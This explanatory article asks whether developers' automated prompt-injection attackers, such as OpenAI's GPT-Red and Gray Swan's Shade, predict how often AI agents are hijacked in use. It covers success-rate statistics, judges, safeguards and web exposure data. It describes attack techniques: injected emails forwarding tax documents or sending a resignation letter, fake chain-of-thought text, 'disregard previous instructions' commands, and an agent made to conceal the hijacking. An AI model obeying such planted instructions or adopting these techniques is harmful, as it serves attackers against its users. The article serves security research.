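# Do developers' own automated attackers predict how often AI agents are successfully attacked in use?

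## Prompt injection and the automated attackers developers build

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a code terminal. To fulfil a request, it opens pages and files, decides on a next step and carries it out, often many times before it reports back. ChatGPT Atlas, the browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, has an agent mode that reads web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. Anthropic offers a similar agent as a Chrome extension, and Google has built one into Chrome.

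In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or a shared document, so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. The attack is possible because agents have to read text written by strangers to do their work.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the agent to summarise their unread email. One message is from an attacker and contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The agent has to read the message to summarise it, and if it follows the instruction, the attacker gets the documents without breaking into the account.

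A user may never notice that an agent has been hijacked. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that contestants in a public attack contest succeeded thousands of times, even though in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign of the hijacking.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because a language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one long sequence of text. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). Developers try to restore that boundary through training. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), a paper from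 OpenAI, describes the usual method, which is called the instruction hierarchy. The developer labels each piece of text by its source and trains the model to obey the system and the developer first, then the user, and to give tool outputs the least authority. The trained model does this most of the time but not always, so developers express an agent's resistance as a rate.

The email case is an *indirect* injection because the attack arrives in third-party material. OpenAI also tests *direct* injection, in which the user's own message tries to override the instructions of the company that deployed the model. The same model can get very different results on the two forms, so a published figure means little unless readers know which form it describes. The indirect form is more worrying for agents in use. In the July 2026 system card (the safety report released with a new model) for Claude Opus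 5, Anthropic points out that a single attack text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes the page, without the attacker choosing a victim. The harm is worst when the agent can both see private data and act on the user's behalf.

### Why developers automate the attack

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) defines red teaming as the structured use of people or AI to explore the risks of a new system. At first people did most of this work, but developers soon found that manual testing had limits for agents. Google DeepMind (2025) found manual search for injections slow and inefficient, especially while the models kept changing, so it built an automated system to probe its Gemini models instead. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement accompanying the paper by Wallace and colleagues, adds that human exercises produce good attacks, but too few and too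 similar to train a model on.

An in-house attacker is an automated system that a developer runs against its own agents, whether the developer built the system or obtained it elsewhere. Developers use it to find vulnerabilities before outsiders do and to produce training data. After running it against a new agent, they can also, with little extra work, calculate the share of attacks that succeeded. OpenAI and Anthropic now publish these attack success rates in their system cards.

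A person deciding whether to give an agent access to a mailbox wants to know how often it will be hijacked, and publications differ on whether the attack success rate can be read as a forecast of that. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* presents an automated attack test as a way to estimate the risk. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. Anthropic calls its own test conditions "deliberately permissive" because the attacker can practise on the test cases and may try many times. Wallace and colleagues write that one of their tests gives a higher rate than real attackers would achieve, because they switched off the safeguards around the model.

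All of these cautions suggest that the published rate is too high. But an in-house attacker can also make the rate too low, because it may never try a trick that works well for outsiders. How far the two errors cancel depends a good deal on how the attacker works, and the designs differ a lot.

### From repeated guessing to trained attackers

Nearly every design uses scenarios, which are fixed test set-ups with a task from a user, a slot for the attack text, and a harmful action that counts as success. In one of Google's scenarios, the user has mentioned a passport or social security number earlier in a made-up conversation and now asks the agent to summarise the latest email, whose contents the attacker controls. The attack succeeds if the agent emails the number to the attacker and fails if it only summarises the email. An attempt is one attack text tried once against one agent in one scenario.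 The automated attackers differ in how they produce the text for the next attempt.

The simplest automated attacker is a best-of-N attacker, which draws up to N attack texts from a stock of known techniques, tries them all, and keeps whatever works. Anthropic described one when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. It tries and combines many injection techniques already known to be effective, with 100 attempts in each test environment, and Anthropic used it to compare versions of its Chrome extension. Repetition alone makes such an attacker strong. If every attempt had an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in N attempts would be 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, so a technique that works once in a hundred tries would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 63% of the time. The true gain is usually smaller because real attempts are not independent, and an agent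 that resists a technique once will probably resist close variants of it. The attacker is also limited by the techniques in its stock.

Dziemian and colleagues list several search methods, which base each new attempt on earlier ones. Genetic algorithms keep a pool of attack texts, alter and recombine them, and carry the best scorers into the next round. Gradient-based methods use the model's internals to calculate which change to the text would most raise the probability of the wanted behaviour, make that change, and repeat. In iterative refinement, a second language model reads the agent's reply to a failed attack and writes a better one. Wallace and colleagues object that the optimisation methods often need access to the model's internals and a great many queries, and that the attacks they produce transfer poorly to new models and settings. A developer has the access and can run that many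 queries. Poor transfer is the more serious drawback for forecasting, because a text that works only against the exact model under test is weak evidence of what an outside attacker would send.

Wallace and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains by learning from its failures. They took an ordinary language model without safety training, left its parameters fixed, and had it try to make other models violate their higher-priority instructions. The attacker made either N independent attempts or N attempts in sequence, where it could read the result of each before writing the next. More attempts helped in both conditions, but for the same number of queries the sequential attacker succeeded on more of the test cases, and the gap widened as the number of queries increased. These were direct injections, so the size of the gap may differ for injections in emails and web pages. Even so,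 the strength of an attack with 100 attempts depends on whether the attacker can read the result of each one.

The third family trains the attacker itself, using reinforcement learning. The model writes attacks and receives a reward that depends on whether they work, and training adjusts its parameters to make high-reward attacks more likely. A known problem is that an attacker that finds one reliable trick keeps earning rewards by repeating it, so the developer learns about only one vulnerability. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that previous methods usually produced attacks that were either varied or effective, but rarely both. Its method has one stage that generates a varied list of goals for attacks and another that trains an attacker to reach them.

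### OpenAI's attacker for Atlas

On 22 December 2025 OpenAI described an attacker of the trained kind, aimed at the Atlas browser agent. It is a language model, and it produces an attack in these steps:

1. The attacker starts from a harmful task that the agent should end up performing, such as sending an email or making a bank transaction.
2. In the middle of its own reasoning, before it has settled on anything, it drafts a candidate injection and sends it to a simulator.
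3. The simulator plays out what the Atlas agent would do if it came across that text. It returns a full trace of the agent's behaviour, with both its reasoning and its actions.
4. The attacker uses the trace to revise the injection and runs the simulation again. It can go round this loop several times.
5. It commits to a final version.
6. Success or failure feeds back into training as a reward, and the attacker's parameters shift accordingly. OpenAI did not publish the formula for the reward.

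Within a single attack, the attacker improves one text by watching one victim. Training over thousands of attacks also improves its general skill, including its skill at using the simulator.

The trace in step 3 gives the attacker much more information than a pass or fail result. When an email fails, the trace shows whether the agent overlooked the planted text, read it and treated it as suspicious, or started to follow it and then stopped. Outside attackers do not see this trace because OpenAI withholds its models' full reasoning from users, and OpenAI relies on this advantage to keep its attacker ahead of theirs.

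OpenAI gave several reasons for choosing reinforcement learning. The harmful tasks take many steps and give a signal of success only at the end, which suits the method. The attacker also improves whenever the underlying language model does. Finally, OpenAI argued that the procedure closely resembles how human attackers adapt, by trying strategies and repeating the ones that work. Only this last argument bears on forecasting, and the resemblance is only partial. People do learn by trial and error, but without a simulator that shows them the target agent's reasoning, and nothing in the procedure makes the automated attacker choose the goals a thief would choose.

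In the published demonstration, the attacker plants an email in a user's inbox with instructions addressed to the agent. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, treats its instructions as authoritative, and sends the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says that most earlier automated work had produced much simpler failures, such as a particular string of words or a single unintended use of a tool, whereas this attacker could steer an agent through harmful sequences of tens or even hundreds of steps.

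OpenAI also reported that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in external reports. This does not show whether people could find attacks that the automated search would miss, which matters more for a forecast. OpenAI's December post does not give the number of scenarios or the share of attacks that worked, before or after the repairs. It supports the claim that serious attacks on Atlas existed, but does not show how common or reliable they were.

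Some outside experts doubted that finding more attacks would change much. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that red teaming and AI-based vulnerability hunting can catch obvious failures but don't solve the underlying problem, which is that nobody has set clear limits on what these agents may do and whose instructions they should follow.

### The repair loop

OpenAI built the attacker mainly to find weaknesses it could fix. When the attacker discovers a new class of successful attack, OpenAI uses adversarial training to update the agent, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. It rewards the agent for ignoring the planted instructions and continuing with the user's task. In December 2025, OpenAI had just used this process to produce a new version of the Atlas agent and had already released it to all users.

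OpenAI also uses the traces to strengthen safeguards outside the model. They may show that a monitor should have caught the attack, or that the standing instructions in the agent's context need rewording. OpenAI watches for attacks on its products, and it can copy real adversaries' techniques into the loop and defend against them there. To the extent that it does this, the in-house attacker is modeled on real ones, which is a better basis for a forecast than a general similarity in method.

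The same automated attacker may supply both the attacks used to train the agent and those used to test it. If the attacker's success rate falls after a round of repairs, the agent may have become better at resisting injections in general, or only at resisting this attacker's style of injection.

### What changed in 2026

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is a much larger version of the same idea. The main change is that the attacker and defenders now train together, which is called self-play. In each round, the training system picks an environment, one defender from a varied population, a place to insert the attack, and a goal for the attacker, such as deleting a directory or sending a secret key to an outside server. The attacker drafts texts in files, tests them on the defender as often as its budget allows, and submits one. A mixture of programs and language models then checks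 that the attack follows the rules, and attacks that break them earn nothing. If the attack passes, the system inserts the text and lets the defender continue. The attacker earns a reward if the harmful action happens, and the defender earns one for resisting and still finishing the user's task. Training then updates both, so attacks that worked earlier tend to stop working and the attacker has to find new ones.

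The rules define a threat model, meaning what the attacker knows and controls. GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a small set of files without special privileges. It could replace one search result, but not the user's own file of standing instructions for the agent. It normally sees the user's latest message and the original content of the item it is about to corrupt. After a test, it sometimes sees the defender's full trace, and often the probabilities the defender assigned to the words it produced. A criminal who controls one web page could plausibly make the permitted changes, but seeing the trace and probabilities implies the access of somebody inside OpenAI.

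Wallace and colleagues included a varied population of defenders in the training because an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then replayed the attacks that had beaten each defender against the other eight. Many failed to transfer, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had learned to look for the particular weakness of the model it was attacking.

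The style of attack also changed during training. Early on, the attacker wrote crude commands to disregard previous instructions. Later it wrote text that imitates the defender's private reasoning, so that the defender treats the planted passage as its own earlier reasoning and acts on it. Wallace and colleagues call this a fake chain-of-thought attack and note that Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell discovered it at about the same time. This is a small piece of evidence in favour of forecasting, since an in-house attacker and outside researchers found the same weakness independently.

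OpenAI also tested GPT-Red against an agent that Andon Labs had built to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the agent and practised on a simulation, and OpenAI then used its attack on the live machine. The attack achieved all the goals OpenAI had set: it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Success in simulation therefore carried over to a working system. However, this was only one system, and OpenAI describes the simulation as a close mirror of the real deployment. An outside attacker would not have had that simulation.

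OpenAI spent about as much computing power on GPT-Red as on the reinforcement learning of its recent production models, and used its attacks to train GPT-5.6. Weaker precursors had already helped to train earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also applies reinforcement learning to automated attackers and discusses training attacker and defender together, so the approach is no longer unique to OpenAI. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, September 2026) describes the same design at a larger scale. By then, recent models almost never failed two of OpenAI's older injection tests, and OpenAI dropped both. OpenAI published its own results alongside those of a test by Gray Swan, a security company that also runs the contest described by Dziemian and colleagues.

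Google treats the automated attacker as one layer among several. For the agent in Chrome, Google describes red teaming alongside a separate model that vets each action without seeing untrusted content, limits on which sites the agent may touch, and requests for the user's confirmation at critical steps. SecurityWeek reports that Google's automated systems generate malicious websites in a sealed-off environment and prioritize attacks through advertisements and content posted by users. That choice is based on the view that real attackers can buy an advertisement or leave a comment on a respectable site far more easily than they can take the site over. Gavish (2026) wrote in April, in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, that injection is not a problem one solves and moves on from.

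Anthropic now relies instead on Shade, an attacker built by another company, Gray Swan. Shade combines search, reinforcement learning and insight from human experts who stay involved as it improves. Gray Swan says that Shade is powered by adversarial agents based on language models. The company's product page, *Find Your AI Vulnerabilities Before an Attack*, adds that Shade draws on its database of attacks, and the company credits more than 23,000 researchers with the attacks it tests against. Shade is in-house in the sense that Anthropic runs it on its own models, but it probably draws partly on outsiders' knowledge. It should therefore be less likely than an attacker trained only by machine to miss methods that people already use, though it may have other faults as a forecaster.

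In the tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, Gray Swan's attacker, Shade, attacked coding agents in 40 scenarios and agents that operate a computer's graphical interface in 14, with 200 attempts at each scenario. Shade had been trained on the same 40 coding scenarios, but against an earlier set of models. Anthropic presents the results as robustness against attackers who adapt. Shade had adapted thoroughly to the coding scenarios, but its training had not adapted it to Claude Opus 5. A determined outsider with access to the released model could try to adapt an attack to it.

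Anthropic's browser test changed more. In November 2025, Anthropic published results from its best-of-N attacker and wrote that human security researchers consistently beat automated systems at discovering creative attacks. In the July 2026 test, professional red-teamers supply the attacks, with ten attempts at each of 129 environments that the models never saw in training. The 2025 and 2026 browser figures therefore reflect different attackers as well as different agents, so a drop from one to the other cannot be attributed to the agent alone.

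## What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which a tester judges that the attack worked. The two shares can differ widely. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, it published a browser test with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, which it calls environments. Without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, 31.5% of attempts succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8% of the scenarios. Both figures are attack success rates for the same agent under the same attacks, so quoting one without saying whether it counts attempts or scenarios may mislead readers by a factor of two.

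### What the percentage estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate and ask what it estimates. They start with the example of a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years. That figure describes the people in the trial, but doctors care about future patients, so it is useful to them only as an estimate of survival in that larger group. If a researcher compared three-year survival on the old drug with two-year survival on the new one, a bigger trial would not fix the comparison, because the two numbers estimate different things. The team argues that comparisons of attack success rates often go wrong in the same way.

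Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model comply with a harmful request, but they intend the argument for other kinds of red teaming too. In their framework, three things define the quantity that an ASR estimates:

- The success criteria state exactly which behaviour counts as a successful attack.
- The distribution of attack goals states what attackers want and how often they want each thing.
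- The conditions state what the attacker may know, control and spend.

In Google's email scenario, the success criterion is that the agent sends the user's passport or social security number to the attacker. A distribution of goals would show how often attackers want identity numbers rather than something else, such as a payment. The conditions would include the attacker's control of one email, the number of attempts it gets, and whether it sees the agent's replies. Changing any of these can change the true probability of success, even if the agent stays the same.

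The tester must also decide how to combine attempts. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds in a given scenario, a one-attempt ASR estimates the average of *p* over all scenarios. If a scenario instead counts as broken when any of K independent attempts succeeds, the ASR estimates the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)^K, which is usually much larger. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed these two measures. Huang and colleagues had reported that their jailbreaking method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and a rival method on 31%. But they could pick the most promising of 392 responses to each request for their own method, and had only one response per request for the rival. Some of the gap may be real, but we can't tell how much from those two numbers.

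Repeated sampling alone can produce a high attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 supposedly harmful requests from another study and sent them to Meta's Llama 2 7B without any attack technique, sampling 50 responses to each at a setting that makes the output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaking methods in the original study scored 88%, although with a slightly different judge.

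Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison of ASRs. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that comparing the two underlying quantities would support the claim being made. The second is measurement validity, which means that each ASR accurately measures its own quantity.

Equating an agent's in-house ASR with its risk in use, meaning the number of successful attacks per task (the compromise rate), is not coherent because the two quantities differ in almost every component. Developers, rather than criminals, choose the goals in a test. GPT-Red sometimes sees the target's full reasoning, which outsiders do not. The denominators also differ, because every scenario in an injection test contains an attack, whereas many tasks in use contain none. Anthropic's browser rates also exclude injections that the model never viewed because it took another route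 through the pages. An ASR of 1% therefore does not mean that attackers hijack one task in a hundred.

An in-house ASR could still predict the compromise rate without equalling it, for instance if agents with lower ASRs reliably suffered fewer successful attacks in use. This is more likely if the goals and conditions in the test resemble the real ones. Chouldechova and colleagues, for example, accept a comparison of a chatbot's weaknesses across types of harm if the testers' requests follow the distribution of harmful requests that users send to the deployed system. The equivalent for agents would be a set of scenarios whose injections follow the distribution of those that agents encounter in use. Anthropic's browser scenarios are purpose-built web environments, so the mix of attacks in them may not match the mix on the web.

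A measurement can be invalid even when the quantity is well defined, because the test cases may not represent it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying with one of them would clearly break the rules, but seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that answers most of them gets a high ASR while doing little wrong. A test of agents would have the same fault if it counted actions that do the user no harm as successful attacks.

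### How the number of tries changes the rate

An attack success rate can climb quickly with repeated tries. On a benchmark by Gray Swan, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.7% after one try, 33.6% after ten and 63.0% after a hundred. In *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, Willison (2025) transcribed these figures from the chart in Anthropic's announcement.

If every attempt in every scenario had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would be 1 − 0.953^10, or about 38%, after ten tries and about 99% after a hundred. The published rate is a little lower after ten tries and much lower after a hundred, so some scenarios must be much harder to break than others.

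A simple model shows how uneven the scenarios might be. Suppose that attacks never work in 37% of scenarios, and that each attempt in the other 63% has a 7.5% chance of success. The overall success rate would then be 4.7% after one try, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, which is almost exactly what the chart shows. Three numbers are not enough to establish that the scenarios really divide like this. Attacks in the 37% might have a small chance of success instead of none, in which case a thousand tries would break some of those scenarios. But the one-try rate is a poor guide to persistent attackers, because an average of 4.7% is compatible with many scenarios that such an attacker would almost certainly break, alongside others where the attacker would probably fail.

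Chouldechova and colleagues showed the same effect directly. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests from Llama 2 chat models at each of many settings, including different temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. The one-response ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, many requests that had almost no chance of success gained a small one, while the chance fell for many others. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average, but the requests that gained a small chance became more likely to succeed at least once in 49 tries.

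Repeated attempts can also change which of two agents looks safer. In the coding test that Anthropic published with Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 and 2.34% against the older Opus 4.7, a threefold difference. Both models were tested with thinking on (reasoning before they act) and without safeguards. After 200 attempts per scenario, the rates were 57.5% for Opus 4.8 and 60.0% for Opus 4.7, a difference of one scenario out of 40. On this evidence, a buyer worried about a single mass-mailed injection should prefer Opus 4.7, but one worried about a persistent attacker has no reason to prefer either model.

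An attack success rate depends on which attacks are tried as well as how many. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes the 4.7% as the success rate of a single "very strong" attack, which is more accurate than Willison's summary that single attempts at prompt injection work one time in twenty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 explains that Gray Swan took the attacks from a contest with thousands of expert participants and selected those that had worked against several models, so an ordinary attacker's first attempt would probably succeed less often.

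The series also seems to cover more than indirect injections, such as those in emails and web pages, which are the main concern for users of agents. The 2025 card has one chart for indirect injections alone and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, and success rates were higher in the second. In the system card for the next model, Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives Opus 4.5 a rate of 16.5% after a hundred tries, counting only indirect injections and correcting some grading errors. The 63% therefore probably includes attacks by users themselves, and the 16.5% is more relevant to whether a stranger's email can hijack an agent.

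Changing the attacker can matter even more. In Anthropic's original test of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, no attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking, even when Shade had 200 attempts per scenario. Anthropic then worked with Gray Swan on a stronger version of the attacker, which succeeded on 28.0% of single attempts against the same model and in 78.6% of scenarios within 200 attempts. The rate rose because the attacker was stronger, not because the model had become less safe. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the conditions on the attacker had changed, so the original 0% and the later 28.0% estimate different quantities.

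### From attempts to scenarios

In November 2025, Anthropic published browser results from its best-of-N attacker. Opus 4.5 had an ASR of 8.0% on its own, 7.6% with the old safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. The last figure means that 1.4% of the attacks the model encountered succeeded, not that the attacker succeeded in 1.4% of the scenarios. The attacker had up to 100 attempts in each scenario.

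If 1.4% of attempts succeed and the attacker makes 100 attempts per scenario, the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds could be anywhere from 1.4% to 100%. It is 1.4% if every attempt works in a few scenarios and none works in the rest. The successes could also be spread across every scenario, because there are 1.4 of them per scenario on average. If all attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker would succeed at least once in 1 − 0.986^100 of the scenarios, or about 76%.

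Anthropic's sample sizes narrow the range slightly. Each bar in the chart represents about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so at 100 attempts per scenario, the test probably had about 22 to 32 scenarios. One broken scenario out of 32 is about 3%, so 3% is a more realistic lower limit than 1.4%, while the upper limit stays at 100%.

Judging by later data, the true share was probably well below 76%. For the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic expanded the browser test to 389 scenarios, cut the attempts to ten per scenario, and reported success rates both per attempt and per scenario. Against Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, attacks succeeded on 6.40% of attempts and at least once in 18.77% of scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, about 48% of scenarios would have had at least one success, so the successes were heavily concentrated in a small share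 of scenarios. Against Opus 4.5 with the updated safeguards and without extended thinking, attacks succeeded on 0.40% of attempts and in 1.54% of scenarios (six of 389).

Still, these results cannot replace the missing November figure, because both the scenarios and the number of attempts had changed. They are more useful as a reason to publish both units every time. The share of attempts is closer to the risk from an attacker who sends one injection and moves on, while the share of scenarios is closer to the risk from one who keeps trying in the same situation until something works.

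### What counts as success, and who judges it

A developer cannot usually have experts examine every attempt, so it uses a judge, which may be a person, a simple program or another language model. Chouldechova and colleagues show how the judge's mistakes carry over into the rate. Let α be the true probability of success, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. For single attempts, the expected ASR is

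TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When α is small, nearly all attempts are failures, so even a low rate of false positives can make up much of the published rate. Anthropic found that the judge in its November 2025 browser test, a smaller model called Claude Haiku 4.5, missed almost no real successes but sometimes counted failures as successes. Anthropic therefore called its estimate conservative. If the judge had wrongly flagged 1% of failed attacks (an invented figure), a published rate of 1.4% would mean a true rate of about 0.4%. In Anthropic's later browser tests, a program inside each scenario checks whether the injection succeeded.

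The judge's errors can also vary from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give a hypothetical case of two systems that attackers each break half the time. A judge that is 80% accurate on both can still produce success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. They also cite a real case, from a jailbreaking study by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, in which two judges ranked the same two models in opposite order. A judge based on fixed rules gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

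Even a perfect judge needs a rule for how far an attack must get to count as a success. An agent that reads an injected instruction to forward tax documents might open the right folder and then stop, ask the user for permission, or attach the wrong file. In each case, the agent has started to follow the instruction but hasn't completed the attacker's goal. WASP, a 2025 benchmark for web agents, measured both stages and found that agents began to follow injections much more often than they completed the attacker's goal, partly because agents at the time often failed at multi-step tasks.

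WASP's figures are out of date, but whether a test counts completed goals or first steps still affects how people should read its ASR. If a test counts only completed goals, an agent can look secure because it is too clumsy to finish the attack, and the ASR can rise when a developer releases a more capable agent that is no more willing to follow injected instructions. If the test counts every first step, the ASR includes attacks that a confirmation request would have stopped or that the agent would have abandoned. Completed goals are closer to the harm that users suffer, but first steps are better evidence of whether the model can tell an injected instruction from a real one.

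Testers can also make the criterion stricter, as Dziemian and colleagues did by requiring concealment in most scenarios. That requirement fits an attacker who wants continued access, but a thief who needs only one payment may not care if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

### With and without safeguards

The browser test for Claude Opus 4.8 shows how much the protections around a model can change the result. Anthropic reported these success rates:

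| Opus 4.8 in the browser | Attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios, no safeguards | Attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With thinking | 31.5% | 62.8% | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Without thinking | 17.8% | 46.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With thinking on, the safeguards cut the share of successful attempts by a factor of about 60, but the share of broken scenarios by a factor of only 16. Five of the 129 scenarios (3.9%) were still broken.

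According to the system card, professional red-teamers developed the browser attacks against the older Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked the browser agent "31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged", but it described an attacker that adapted in real time rather than this reuse of earlier attacks. The 31.5% is also not an automated attacker's rate, because people found the attacks. Anthropic notes that attacks developed on Opus 4.7 may miss weaknesses specific to Opus 4.8, so an attacker who practised on Opus 4.8 itself might have done better.

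VentureBeat also compared this figure with OpenAI's result for GPT-5.5, a robustness score of 0.963, and rightly concluded that the two do not belong on one scale. If the score is one minus the success rate, it corresponds to an ASR of 3.7%. But OpenAI used known attacks and tested only connectors, which link the model to outside services, whereas Anthropic used new attacks on a browser agent. The comparison lacks conceptual coherence because the two results measure different things, and more test cases would not change that.

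Which column applies to an agent in use depends on how it is deployed. According to VentureBeat, the 0.5% is for Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, with all their safeguards. A company that builds an agent on the model through Anthropic's programming interface does not get those safeguards automatically, so the 31.5% is closer to its situation unless it adds safeguards of its own. The same caution applies to newer results. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios for Claude Opus 5, but describes the model as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software.

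Safeguards helped more in the coding test than in the test of agents that operate a graphical interface. In the coding test, with thinking on, they reduced Shade's success against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% of single attempts and from 57.5% to 37.5% of scenarios after 200 attempts. In the graphical interface test, they lowered the single-attempt rate only from 7.14% to 5.11%, and the rate after 200 attempts rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Anthropic traced the increase to one of the 14 scenarios, in which the attacker failed all 200 attempts without safeguards but succeeded once in 200 attempts with them. A scenario counts as broken whether one attempt succeeds or all 200 do, so with only 14 scenarios, that one success raised the published rate by seven percentage points.

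## How often agents meet attacks in use, and how often those succeed

An agent in use may get through thousands of tasks without meeting an attack, so the risk to its user depends on two rates. The exposure rate is how often the agent meets an attack, per task or per page read. The field success rate is the share of those attacks that succeed. Multiplying the two gives the compromise rate, which is the number of successful attacks per task:

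compromise rate = exposure rate × field success rate.

This assumes that a task meets at most one attack. If some tasks meet several, the exposure rate has to count every attack, and the product can exceed the share of tasks that are successfully attacked, because more than one attack may succeed in the same task. Multiplying a rate per page by the number of pages the agent reads per task gives a rate per task.

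Suppose an agent meets an attack in one task out of 10,000, and 2% of these attacks succeed (both numbers are invented). The agent is then compromised in two of every million tasks. If the developer halves the success rate while attackers plant five times as many injections, the compromise rate rises to five per million, even though the agent has become more robust.

An in-house ASR is evidence only about the field success rate, and the developer measures that ASR on a different mix of attacks from the one agents meet in use. The field success rate is a weighted average, *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, where each *s* is the agent's failure rate against one kind of attack and each *w* is that kind's share of the attacks met in use. At best, a test measures some of the *s* values correctly, but its designers determine the weights in its average.

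The weights can matter a great deal. Suppose skilled attacks succeed 30% of the time and crude ones 0.1%. A test made up of skilled attacks gives an ASR of 30%. If only 1% of the attacks in use are skilled, the field success rate is about 0.4%. But that 1% accounts for three quarters of the successes, so a count of injections found in the wild, most of them crude, could miss the attacks that cause most of the successes.

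### Injections on the public web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the best estimate of exposure in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). Machine-learning detectors were impractical at that scale, so the team searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections and got 27,860 matches.

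Many of these matches came from tutorials, news articles and code examples that only discuss injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about 8 pages per million.

The injections were concentrated on 285 hosts, with an average of 34 affected pages each, so an agent that never visits those hosts would meet none of them. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on less popular ones, although rates were higher on job listing and shopping sites, including some popular ones. An agent that looks for jobs or compares products may therefore have more exposure than one that reads the news.

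Site owners had planted about 81% of the injections. Outsiders had planted the rest, mostly in material such as job postings and marketplace listings, with only 220 in comments and other user posts. Outsiders' injections appeared on about 2 pages per million. They are the closest match in the crawl to a case that Google prioritizes in its automated tests, where an attacker plants text on someone else's respectable site.

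The team added 3,312 injections from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, to describe the injections in more detail. These additions can't be used to estimate exposure, because the team found them by searching for pages containing the phrases. Fifty-four templates, each a wording with small variations, account for 95% of the combined set of 15,387 injections.

Few of the injections resemble those in a developer's test. More than half, 8,894, are meant to disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce garbage, and the most common template is a request for random numbers. Some injections have several aims. The set includes 4,093 meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, 3,096 meant to make bots reveal themselves, and 1,521 meant to promote a product, a website or a job candidate. Only 13 are meant to extract data: nine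 request the system's standing instructions and four request secrets. Destructive commands, such as deleting a database, appear in 157. In Google's email scenario, by comparison, every attack is meant to steal an identity number.

Many of the injections are also older than the agents that developers now test. Khodayari and colleagues found copies from a year earlier in the Internet Archive for 8,620 of the affected pages, and about 66% of those copies already contained an injection. Those injections were online by October 2024, a year before OpenAI launched Atlas. The team concludes that data scrapers and crawlers are the main targets.

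### How often models obeyed them

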